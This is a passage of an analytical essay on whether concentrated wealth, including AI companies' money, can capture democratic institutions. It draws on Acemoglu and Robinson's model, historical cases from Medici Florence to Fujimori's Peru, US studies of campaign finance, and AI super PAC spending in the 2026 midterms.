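Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. The war ended slavery and freed men gained the vote, but the South kept its plantations and its cheap, uneducated workforce, and income per head stayed at about half the US average until the 1940s. The same families kept much of the land. The historian Jonathan Wiener followed 236 elite planter families in five Alabama counties. Of the families in the elite in 1850, 110 remained in 1860 and 101 in 1870, so the war and emancipation seem to have removed few of them. During a debate on giving land to freed slaves, the congressman George Washington Julian asked what use abolition would be "if the old agricultural basis of aristocratic power shall remain".

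The planters kept their power through restrictive laws and violence as well as lobbying. In 1865 Alabama's legislature passed a vagrancy law and a law against luring workers away from their employers, which made it harder for freed people to leave. The Ku Klux Klan terrorised those who tried. After federal troops withdrew in 1877, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from most black citizens and many poor white ones. Violence counts as de facto power in the model, but disenfranchisement changes de jure power. A state that removes voters from the rolls has not kept its institutions intact, so the South is weak evidence that wealth by itself can cancel votes. Acemoglu and Robinson say their cases are meant to illustrate the model, not test it.

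The end of the system fits the model better. By the late 1950s machines picked half the cotton in the main cotton states, and black workers were leaving in large numbers, so planters had less to gain from holding wages down. The civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 made it harder for planters to control politics. These changes all happened within about twenty-five years, so nobody can tell from this one case which mattered most.

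### From landowners to AI companies

Applying the model to AI requires interpretation. The landowners' total wealth does not appear in the equations. A landowner's spending depends on how much he stands to gain, and nothing limits it to what he can afford. On this view, a company with a trillion dollars is dangerous to parliament only if it has a great deal to lose from parliament's decisions.

The planters profited from cheap labour, but an AI company whose software does the work has no wages to hold down. It would instead be defending its profits against taxes, merger bans and new competitors. The size of those profits depends on competition. For the company imagined earlier, which would do a third of American work, a 10 per cent tax on profits would cost about $5 billion a year at a 1 per cent margin and $160 billion at 30 per cent. Competition between AI companies would therefore protect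 parliament as well as customers, because each company would have less profit to defend.

AI might also raise φ, for example by making it cheaper to draft bills, find persuadable voters or follow every committee in every state. The essay *Harms of AI* argues that unregulated AI may damage both competition and democratic debate, though it concedes there is no conclusive evidence that these harms are imminent or substantial. Trade unions and campaign groups could use the same tools, but the model cannot represent this because its citizens cannot invest in power.

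The number of owners matters too. With the formula and the starting numbers above, the citizens' chance of winning would change as follows.

| Change | Citizens' chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The prize per member doubles | 10% |
| Money buys twice as much power | about 10% |
| Five members share the same total prize, instead of ten | 10% |
| Surges in citizens' strength are half as large | 10% |
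| Citizens lose the same amount of strength in every period | 20% |

A group of five does better than a group of ten because each member gets a larger share of the prize and so has more reason to contribute. Acemoglu and Robinson note that this result, too, depends on their choice of equations, since a smaller group also has fewer contributors.

Unequal members can be even more effective. The landowners win most often when one of them pays the whole cost. In the example, that landowner spends an extra 5 in a democracy instead of 0.5, so preventing democracy saves them ten times as much. An industry with one large company and several small ones might behave like this, with the large company paying for lobbying that benefits them all.

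The last row of the table is a reason for caution. If AI took over most jobs, strikes would lose much of their force. In the model, a steady loss of strength does not change how often citizens win, because the rich cut their spending by the same amount. Citizens win less often only if their surges shrink, so that the occasional general strike or mass protest no longer takes the rich by surprise. It is hard to believe that a permanent loss of bargaining power would do citizens no harm at all. This result depends on the same assumptions as invariance, so anyone who finds it implausible has equal reason to doubt exact cancellation.

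### Does the elite want the same thing?

All the landowners in the model want low wages, so whatever one of them spends on politics helps the rest. But when AI companies are rivals, their spending can cancel out. Suppose Alder spends 15 to stop a bill that would break it up, and Birch spends 12 to pass it. The industry has spent 27, but if their money is equally effective, citizens face net opposition of only 3. AI donors in the United States also do not all back the same side. The model therefore fits best for measures that unite AI companies, such as a tax on the whole industry.

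Even owners with the same goal may act against their common interest. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models owners of capital who replace workers with machines while the workers decide whether to revolt. If a revolt succeeds, the owners lose their capital. Revolt becomes more likely as the owners' income grows relative to wages. For example, if the owners have a 75 per cent chance of surviving when workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the model gives them a 50 per cent chance when workers receive half. Each owner ignores this danger when buying a machine, because one machine hardly affects it, so together they automate more than is good for them.

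A state that served the owners as a group would want to limit the danger of revolt. With no other tool, it would hold automation down to the level that gives workers the highest total wages. It could allow more automation if it placated workers with public services or repressed them. Public services get more expensive as automation spreads, while repression costs a fixed share of output. Acemoglu and colleagues find that as capital accumulates, such a state eventually chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak. This holds even when companies can also create new kinds of work for people.

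Starting from a democracy, the owners eventually prefer a coup if taxes are high enough. When capital is very abundant, they do so if the tax rate exceeds

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

where R is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway. If repression costs 20 per cent of output and fails 5 per cent of the time, the threshold is 24 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. At a cost of 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 14.5 per cent.

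These owners destroy democracy, whereas the landowners of the earlier model could tolerate a captured one. This is partly because the owners in *Automation and Repression* can only accept the tax or overthrow the government, and cannot lobby against the tax or finance a friendlier party. If they could get the tax repealed for less than the cost of repression, they would have little reason to risk a coup. Balcázar (2025), in *A theory of redistributive conflict for the age of automation*, does include lobbying and campaign contributions. In that model, companies and workers both choose how much to put into politics instead of production. Balcázar finds that automation's effect on redistribution depends on whether it comes from robots, which add capital, or AI, which removes the need for skill.

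## Has private wealth ever controlled a government whose institutions stayed in place?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, landowners turn money into power, but the equations do not specify what they buy. Real landowners and bankers have to buy something specific, such as a place on a list of candidates or a worker's vote. Historians and economists have identified what was bought in Renaissance Florence, Montana in 1903, rural Chile before 1958, villages in western India, and Peru in the 1990s. In Peru, unlike the other cases, the buyer was the government's own intelligence chief.

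### Florence under the Medici

*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes Florence's system for stopping any one family from taking over the republic. Neighbourhoods and guilds submitted lists of citizens, usually every five years. A commission voted on each name, and the approved names went into bags. A notary then drew names at random to fill the three offices that ran the city. Officials served for two to four months and could not return to the same office for a year.

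In the 1420s Florence went to war with Milan, and in some years it spent more than four times as much on mercenaries as it had in the previous decade. Taxes and forced loans could not cover the cost, so the city asked rich citizens for voluntary loans at high interest. Between 1430 and 1432 these loans brought in about 44 per cent as much as the ordinary sources of revenue. Few people could lend on that scale. The richest 0.1 per cent of households held about 14 per cent of all wealth other than real estate, as much as the poorest 90 per cent combined. Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a banking family, became the city's largest lender.

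A rival faction of old families, whom historians call the oligarchs, sent Cosimo into exile in 1433. This adverse decision passed the first three stages of the four-stage test but failed the last, because Cosimo was back within about a year. Padgett and Ansell (1993) explain his return in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*. Cosimo had expected the exile and had moved much of his money out of the city. The oligarchs had not removed enough of his supporters' names from the bags, and in 1434 the lottery happened to put several of them in office. The oligarchs' leader called out armed men to seize the government, but too few came, and citizens who had belonged to neither side joined the call for Cosimo's return.

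After 1434 the notary still drew names, but the Medici controlled which names were in the bags. For the highest offices, officials loyal to the family could put in so few names that they effectively chose the winners. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) traces the family's long dominance to this control of the lists and to special commissions with emergency powers. Belloc and colleagues compared office-holders before and after the takeover. More than a hundred of about five hundred families held office for the first time. But a man's surname and faction now predicted his chances of holding office much better than before, and families that had opposed the Medici lost ground or disappeared from government.

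The Medici family's opponents could no longer gain power in Florence, and the city's officials lost control of foreign policy because foreign princes went to Cosimo's house to settle it. Cosimo served only three two-month terms as head of the government. When people brought him requests, he usually promised to look into the matter and said little else. Padgett and Ansell argue that saying so little gave him power, since others had to guess what he wanted and then tried to provide it.

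Holding office also became profitable. In the decades before the Medici, each extra term in office was associated with a rise of about one percentile in the ranking of citizens by wealth. To test whether office made people richer or richer people held office more often, Belloc and colleagues used the number of times the lottery had drawn each person's name, which was a matter of luck. By this measure the effect was zero, so office itself had apparently not made people richer. Under the Medici, an extra term was associated with a rise of 2.85 percentiles by 1457 and 4.54 by 1480. The lottery was no longer random by then, so the same test can't be used for these figures. But the loan records support the view that officials were enriching themselves. The city had once paid lenders of both factions about the same interest, but under the Medici it paid their supporters more. Belloc and colleagues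 estimate that the Medici machine diverted between 2.75 and 10.6 per cent of direct taxes.

It is less clear how much of this was due to wealth. In the tax records of 1427, the Medici clan had about 200,000 florins. The Strozzi, who sided with the oligarchs, had 296,000. The median family in each faction had about 21,000. Money alone could not have decided the struggle when the other side had as much. Padgett and Ansell put more weight on the pattern of the family's connections. Of 28 Medici marriages in their data, only four were with families from the Medici's own quarter of the city. The family married into old families elsewhere and did business with newly risen families nearby. These two groups disliked each other and rarely met, so both had to work through the Medici. Cosimo did have one advantage over the Strozzi because more of his fortune was in cash, which a city at war needed quickly.

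Florence's institutions also did not stay completely intact. Exile and emergency commissions were old Florentine practices, but the Medici relied on them repeatedly, and in 1480 Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo set up a new Council of Seventy with wide powers. *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (Rubinstein, 1997) examines the complex controls the family built and the republican opposition that survived them.

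The Medici controlled the Florentine republic for sixty years, and their control depended on the family bank, which paid for their loans and favours. Cosimo's successors were worse bankers, and after he died in 1464 the business declined and conspiracies followed. In 1494, with a French army in Italy, the bank failed and Florence drove out Cosimo's great-grandson. The Medici returned in 1512, and this time the republic ended soon afterwards.

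### A shutdown in Montana

The Medici took years to build their control, but in 1903 the Amalgamated Copper Company forced Montana's government to act within a few weeks.

Men from Standard Oil controlled Amalgamated, which owned most of the copper mines around Butte. Its main rival there was a much smaller mine owner, F. Augustus Heinze. American mining law let whoever owned the land where a vein of ore surfaced mine that vein under a neighbour's land. Heinze used this law to claim ore in Amalgamated's mines, and William Clancy, a friendly local judge, tended to rule for him. In October 1903 Clancy blocked $3 million in dividends to shareholders, according to the local history page *Oct. 22* (2012).

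Amalgamated responded by closing its mines, smelter, refineries, sawmills and logging camps. It demanded a law that would let either side in a lawsuit replace a judge it considered biased. Heinze warned a crowd in Butte that if Standard Oil won, "they will bury you in Standard Oil coffins when you die". *Oct. 22* puts the number of jobs lost in the shutdown at 15,000. The magazine American Heritage puts it at 20,000, perhaps four fifths of the state's wage-earners. That share looks too high for a state of about 243,000 people, but the lost jobs were a large part of Montana's total. Banks, railways and shops began to close as well.

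Thousands of people signed petitions asking Governor Joseph Toole to call a special session of the legislature, and he gave in. Amalgamated was so sure of the result that it ended the shutdown before the legislature met, according to the Verdigris Project's *Butte, America's Story Episode 33*. The legislature passed the law. Amalgamated took over Heinze's interests in 1906, according to the National Mining Hall of Fame's *Frederick Augustus Heinze*.

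No official lost any legal power during these weeks, and the mine owners were free to close their own mines. The episode is one of the clearest examples of structural power. Amalgamated made its threat openly, but the term also covers cases where nobody has to threaten anything.

Still, the episode is weaker evidence of control than it first appears. The right to replace a biased judge is reasonable, and Clancy's court was hardly impartial. Montana's previous legislature had passed a similar law, which the state supreme court struck down on technical grounds, so many legislators may have voted for something they wanted anyway. The shutdown clearly decided when they met and what they discussed, but we would have to look at other decisions to know whether Amalgamated could also have made them pass a law they disliked.

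In the decades that followed, the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, Amalgamated's main subsidiary and later its successor, had "almost total control" of Montana, according to a history textbook from the Montana Historical Society. Anaconda employed many people, manipulated the legislature and owned most of the state's newspapers. But it did not always win. In 1924 voters approved a higher tax on mines in a referendum, which bypassed a legislature that the company could influence. On the same day, they voted out Joseph Dixon, the governor who had fought for the tax.

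Anaconda lost its power in stages, not through a single reform. It sold its Montana newspapers in 1959, lost its Chilean mines to nationalisation in 1971, and became part of an oil company in 1977.

### Chilean landlords and the secret ballot

Many farm workers in Chile were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landlord's estate under long-term and often hereditary arrangements. An inquilino who lost his job also lost his home. Until 1958, Chile's political parties printed their own ballots, so a landlord could hand his workers the ballot of the party he preferred and check that they used it.

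In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) explain why landlords could control their workers' votes cheaply. Many employers give workers a somewhat better deal than the workers could get elsewhere. Suppose a place on the estate is worth 100 pesos a month to a worker, and his next best option is worth 80. He would lose 20 pesos a month if the landlord dismissed him, so if he values his vote at 5 pesos, he will vote as the landlord wants rather than lose his place. The landlord already pays the extra 20 pesos to keep a reliable worker, so he gets the vote at no additional cost.

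The threat works only if the landlord can find out how the worker voted. In May 1958 Chile adopted a single official ballot, which listed all the candidates and which voters marked in private. The worker still depended on the estate for his job and home, but the landlord could no longer see how he voted.

Baland and Robinson compared localities with many such patron-client relationships to those with few, before and after the reform. Before 1958, the right-wing parties traditionally linked to the big landowners did much better where these relationships were common. After the reform, they found, this difference "completely disappears".

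The comparison deals with some obvious objections. Estate workers might have been more religious or traditional than other Chileans, but that would not have changed when the ballot paper did. A national swing to the left would have lowered the right's vote everywhere, but would not necessarily have removed the gap between localities. A harder objection is that Chile also legalised the Communist Party again in 1958, and the party may have gained most where there were many poor farm workers. But it would be a considerable coincidence if that had brought the gap to zero.

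Land prices provide a second test. If an estate came with its workers' votes, buyers should have paid for both, and the price should have dropped once the workers could vote freely. Baland and Robinson later studied weekly land prices from August 1956 to December 1960. Bengtsson (2024) reports that prices fell especially sharply in regions with more inquilinos. The study's abstract, as quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, gives a fall of about 26 per cent in areas where inquilino relationships predominated. In an earlier version, Baland and Robinson estimated that political benefits had made up 25 per cent of the value of land.

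Some of the fall in land prices may have come from buyers expecting that free rural voters would eventually elect a Congress that broke up large estates. That expectation would have lowered prices even if landowners had never made any money from their workers' votes. But this explanation also implies that landlords' control over votes had been protecting their property.

The evidence on votes is much stronger than the evidence on laws. Chile passed a modest land reform in 1962 and a far more ambitious one in 1967. The timing suggests that landlords had been keeping land reform off the agenda, but other things changed in those years too, including US pressure for reform across Latin America.

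The secret ballot reform was possible because landlords controlled rural votes but not the whole of Congress, where a coalition of centre and left parties had enough votes to pass it. The reform did not take land or money from anyone. Landlords' control over their workers' votes was also an important factor in Britain until it introduced the secret ballot in 1872, according to Baland and Robinson, whom Bengtsson quotes.

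### Free elections in Maharashtra

India also has a secret ballot, but large landowners in the western state of Maharashtra seem to have kept their political influence despite it. In *Clientelism in Indian Villages*, Anderson, Francois and Kotwal (2015) surveyed households and village councils there. They found that elections were free, fairly counted and well attended, and that the winners were representative of the villagers. Their working paper *One Kind of Democracy* adds that voters believed the results strongly reflected their will.

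Running anti-poverty programmes is one of these councils' main jobs, and many did it badly. India's rural employment guarantee, for example, entitles every rural household to up to 100 days of paid public work a year. This gives landless labourers an income when there is no farm work and a reason to refuse very low wages, so landowners may have to pay more for labour. In a separate article, Anderson, Francois and colleagues (2015) examine how the scheme works in practice. A village council can defeat such a scheme without voting against it, simply by failing to organise any work. The law then passes the first two stages of the four-stage test and fails at the third.

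The poor are a majority in these villages and could elect a different council. Anderson and colleagues explain that they do not because they trade their votes to landowners, who maintain this trade through their position outside politics. Suppose a labourer's family can count on a landowner for a loan when someone falls ill, as long as it supports his candidate. A public work programme might be worth more to the family, but its vote alone will not bring one about, and losing the landowner's help would hurt it immediately. This is again a collective action problem, because if every family reasons this way, the landowner's candidate wins a free election and the village gets no programme.

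With a secret ballot, a landowner cannot see how one family voted, but in a small village he can see the overall result and often has a good idea who supported whom. The secret ballot also protects people much better against threats than against a bargain they want to keep. This is probably why it worked in Chile but is not enough in Maharashtra.

To test their explanation, Anderson and colleagues compared villages by how much land the Marathas, the leading landowning caste, owned and by their share of the population. If landowners use their economic position to control politics, programmes for the poor should do worse where Marathas own most of the land, even if they are a minority of voters. Anderson and colleagues conclude that elite minorities undermine policies that would redistribute income to the poor majority.

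Unlike the Chilean study, this one cannot compare the same villages before and after a reform. Villages where Marathas own most of the land may differ from others in ways that a survey misses. For instance, they may have better soil, which could lead both to large farms and to less need for public work. It is also debatable whether this amounts to control. The villagers get something for their votes, nobody coerces them, and they say they are satisfied with how they are represented. But they would probably bargain differently if they could borrow elsewhere.

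The landowners in these villages were still influential at the time of the study. A later survey of 36 villages elsewhere in India found that landlords had become considerably weaker and that land was no longer the only source of local power, although landownership, caste and personal patronage still mattered.

### What it cost to buy Peru's checks and balances

In the 1990s Peru had opposition parties, regular elections, courts and private television channels. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed people in all of them. He demanded receipts and filmed many of the payments, so that anyone who betrayed him would incriminate themselves too. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts, tapes and later testimony to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

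| | Typical bribe per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million |

The total for judges is a guess, because the records are incomplete. But no plausible correction would close the gap between judges and television.

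Montesinos paid television owners more than politicians, which McMillan and Zoido attribute partly to bargaining power. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could choose from 69 opposition members, so he could easily replace one who asked for too much. He paid twelve to change parties and another five to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. But a single television channel that reported the truth could undo the effect of paying all the others, so each owner could hold out for a large sum.

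The second reason is that other checks depend on publicity. A citizen has little reason to protest alone, and will join in only if she expects many others to do so. If a scandal is on television, she knows about it and also knows that everyone else knows. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is the same for the judiciary. They argue that

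V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

In words, controlling the courts is useful if he also has the media, and worthless if he does not.

The prices are an imperfect measure of this. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them, although many of their companies were deep in debt. The prices also don't reflect Montesinos's mistake of leaving one small cable station, Channel N, alone. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and its owners may have been impossible to bribe anyway.

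Montesinos and Fujimori used these payments to get around several checks in Peru's constitution. The constitution barred Fujimori from a third term, but Congress and the judges on the elections board let him run. Montesinos paid a member of the congressional committee investigating the sources of his money to steer the inquiry away from him. When Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, let his journalists report on the intelligence service, the government took away his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a compliant judge handed the station to other shareholders. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe.

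The bribes in the table total about $43 million a year, less than 0.1% of the economy's annual output of about $50 billion. Many companies, including AI companies, could easily afford that.

But the buyer in Peru, Montesinos, was the government's own intelligence chief, and most of the money came from secret budgets, ministries and state contracts. The case shows how someone can buy off the checks on a government, but not how private wealth can come to control one. The private fortunes belonged to television owners, who were being paid. Montesinos could also offer things that no company can. He decided who rose in the army, steered important cases to friendly judges and arranged for media companies to work off their taxes by carrying government advertisements. A private buyer without these powers would probably have had to pay much more, and would have had to fear the police.

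Peru's institutions were not fully intact either. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections resumed in 1995, but by 1997 about 73 per cent of judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. This change in de jure power made the judges cheaper to bribe.

In September 2000, two opposition politicians got hold of a tape that showed Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's own bookkeeper had taken it from his office. Channel N aired the tape repeatedly, activists showed it on screens in the street, and the other channels soon aired it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. McMillan and Zoido doubt that the tape alone would have brought down the government, since the economy was doing poorly and a rigged election had already brought people into the streets. That same year, tapes implicated Ukraine's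 president, Leonid Kuchma, in election fraud and the harassment of journalists, but he stayed in office.

### Is any of this a guide to large, rich countries?

In all five cases, somebody could withhold something that officials or voters found very hard to replace, and money never worked just by outspending opponents on persuasion. The Medici used loans and control of the bags from which officeholders' names were drawn. Amalgamated used jobs, and Chilean landlords used jobs, homes and a ballot that let them see how people voted. The landowners in Maharashtra had land, caste and perhaps credit, and Montesinos had the powers of the state. The ability to withhold these things mattered more than the size of the fortune, since the Strozzi were also very rich and still lost to the Medici.

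Only Amalgamated clearly meets the definition of a dominant actor. The Medici had equally rich rivals, and the landlords in Chile and Maharashtra were a class of many owners, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model of a landed elite better than the fear of a single all-powerful company. Amalgamated fits that fear best, but the law it forced through was fairly reasonable.

All five cases were also chosen because somebody succeeded for a time, so they show that this kind of control can happen but not how often it does. Estimating that would require counting the rich people and companies that tried and failed, including those a state simply overruled. A democracy should be very worried if five attempts out of ten succeed, but much less so if five out of five hundred do. The list is also biased toward cases with surviving records. Economists can study Florence because it kept its tax registers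 and Peru because Montesinos filmed himself, but they would miss a briber who left no evidence.

The small size of these places further limits the comparison. Florence had fewer than 10,000 households in 1427, and the Indian villages were far smaller. Amalgamated's shutdown put between 6 and 8 per cent of Montana's population out of work. The same share of the United States today would be between 21 and 28 million people, while Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 1.6 million workers there. A company making a threat on that scale would have to withhold something other than jobs, such as a service that the whole country relies on.

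Poverty makes individual voters easier to control. An inquilino, a tenant labourer on a Chilean estate, could lose his home over a vote, and a labourer in Maharashtra may have nobody but a landowner to borrow from. Most voters in rich countries are harder to control this way because they have savings, public benefits or another possible employer. These protections do much less for their representatives, who may still fear a business shutdown or bad publicity.

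Chile is probably the most informative of the five cases for a large democracy. It was a sovereign country of about seven million people with competing parties and a working Congress, and the study compares the same places before and after a single reform. The case partly supports both sides of the argument. Landowners controlled many votes without changing the constitution, but a Congress they did not fully control ended that control by introducing a new ballot paper.

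## Does money decide elections and laws in today's democracies?

Before 1958, a Chilean landlord could check how his workers voted. A company in a rich democracy can't do that, so it has to persuade voters with advertising and win over officials with donations and lobbying. Political scientists have studied how well this works, mostly in the United States, where the records are good.

### Do the rich get the laws they want?

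Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in US policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, recorded where 43 powerful interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

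Middle-income people's views, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64 (zero would mean no relationship). When Gilens and Page added the views of affluent people and interest groups to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically no different from zero. The coefficients were 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. A policy change that four in five affluent people favoured had about a 45 per cent chance of happening, compared with 18 per cent for one that one in five favoured.

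Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things. Only their disagreements show which group has more influence, so a small error in measuring preferences can credit the wrong one. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to show that the model could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent group got its way on 53 per cent of those and the middle-income group on 47 per cent.

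*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns 2015) argues that policies more popular with the affluent also tend to be more popular with everyone else, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still give the middle much of what it wanted. Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get what they want, but say this is no sign of influence when the affluent want the same things. The difference between getting a policy and having influence over it would matter more if AI made ordinary people's interests diverge from those of the affluent. People who live on AI profits and people who have lost their jobs to AI would probably agree on less than a doctor and a bus driver do now.

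The study's affluent people are also far less rich than the owners of an AI company. A household at the 90th income percentile made about $146,000 in 2012. Gilens and Page did not measure political spending, and officials may side with the affluent because they are affluent themselves or because affluent people vote more.

The same data provide a baseline for the four-stage test. Even when four in five Americans favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time, so the failure of a popular bill against Alder would by itself be weak evidence of Alder's influence.

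### What political money buys

Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) separates the effect of spending from this preference by comparing elections to the House of Representatives in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their personal qualities stayed much the same while their spending changed. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

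*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and similarly found that, on average, contact from a campaign had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact could have an effect in primaries and referendums, where voters can't rely on party labels, so a donor who wants to change results has more reason to spend on primaries.

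In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why donors spend so little on politicians if they can buy valuable favours from them. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) illustrates the puzzle with defence companies. They and their employees gave about $13 million in the 2000 election, while the government spent $134 billion on defence contracts. If the donations had secured just 1 per cent of those contracts, each dollar would have brought in about $100 of business, and the companies should have given more. Yet most corporate political action committees gave candidates much less than the law allowed.

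Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in the US Congress. In about three quarters of the results, donations had no significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interests. They concluded that most donors give for the satisfaction of taking part in politics. But small payments do not prove that money buys no influence. Montesinos, the Peruvian intelligence chief, paid members of Peru's Congress little because he could easily replace anyone who asked for more.

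Donations may also buy access to officials without changing their votes. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. A random selection of offices learned that the visitors were donors, while the rest learned only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff attended a meeting in 12.5 per cent of offices in the first group, compared with 2.4 per cent in the second. These figures represent only about a dozen meetings in total, and the experiment did not test whether meetings changed any votes. But it is good evidence that officials treat even ordinary donors differently from other constituents.

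If donations bought large favours, a company should become more valuable when its preferred candidate wins. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) tested this in *Quid Pro Quo?* using very close elections, where luck largely decides the winner. Companies that had supported the winner did no better on the stock market than those that had supported the loser. Shifts in the expected result during Senate campaigns had no detectable effect on share prices either.

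This is strong evidence that ordinary corporate donations do not buy much on average. But a corporate committee may give a candidate only $5,000 per election, while a super PAC can spend millions. The test would also miss a company that can influence whoever wins, for instance because it gives to both sides or because every legislator fears losing its investment. Influence that comes from the fear of losing investment is structural power, and Alder relied on it when it talked about building its data centres abroad.

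Companies may now have more reason to spend on politics. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and raised investment in fixed assets, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. A company can't easily move a data centre when a state raises taxes, so it has a reason to influence the state, though the state also has leverage over the company.

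### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two rival networks of *super PACs* spent money on the November 2026 congressional elections to influence AI policy. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. It started with announced commitments of $140 million, according to NDTV Profit. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* cites election filings showing that its main committee had taken in only about $76 million by mid-October. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows that nearly all of it came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million between them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The last of these gifts came in February.

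Public First wants stricter rules. Its parent organisation has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's $40 million is about five hours of its revenue at current sales. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. But a large gift for other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

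Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and owns the AI company xAI, gave far more than either network. He backed Republicans in general rather than a particular AI policy.

| | Reported total | Total in federal filings | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | about $37 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | over $63 million | about $26 million | 10 of 17 |
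| Elon Musk | $474 million to $515 million | $486 million | 2 of 40 |

The reported totals and win counts for the two networks come from NDTV Profit, which got Public First's total from the group itself. The filings column counts only spending for or against federal candidates. Public First's figure in that column is the sum of $18.5 million for its Democratic arm, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and an older figure of $7.4 million for its Republican arm, from Citation Needed's *Public First*. The higher reported totals probably also include state elections, issue advertising and running costs.

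Some totals may also count the same money twice. Leading the Future's main committee paid out about $52 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then spent it on campaigns.

The $486 million figure for Musk's super PAC donations comes from post-election filings described in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). IBTimes UK's *How Much Did Elon Musk Spend on the Midterms?* (2026) explains that other estimates cover different dates and kinds of giving. The highest estimate is in The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*, which also reports that Musk's own super PAC refunded $20 million after the election.

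### What the win rates show

Leading the Future has the best record in the table, but it mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97 per cent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had an even chance. On average, about 43 of the 48 would then win without its help (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5), slightly more than the 41 who did win.

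Most of the network's candidates in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. It spent between $4.1 million and $5.2 million, depending on the count, on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Sledge found that AI super PACs put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into close general elections.

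Most of the money went into primaries, where it was more likely to affect the result. In March, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans who won primaries in safe Republican seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Winning such a primary all but guarantees a seat in Congress. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates the network backed had won their primaries, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But in primaries too, the network may have backed candidates who were already likely to win. A fair test of the money's effect would compare these candidates with similar ones the network did not support.

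Musk's record is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Donors who want to save a majority give most to candidates in danger, and those candidates often lose. Musk put at least $215 million behind Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who got just under 43 per cent of the vote. Musk said afterwards that he felt foolish, but also that the results might have been much worse without his money. The figure of two winners out of 40 covers only candidates he backed with at least $100,000. In a count that includes smaller donations, 44 of 106 candidates lost.

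The Texas race shows that a huge sum could not buy a Senate seat in a year when voters were turning against Musk's party. Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, made the money a campaign issue. Musk could have given far more. Barrett (2026) calculates in *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* that his political giving up to mid-October came to about 0.05 per cent of his fortune.

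### The primary in Manhattan

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had pledged to stop him and to "aggressively oppose" politicians elsewhere who got in the way of American leadership in AI, according to an article on Encode's website.

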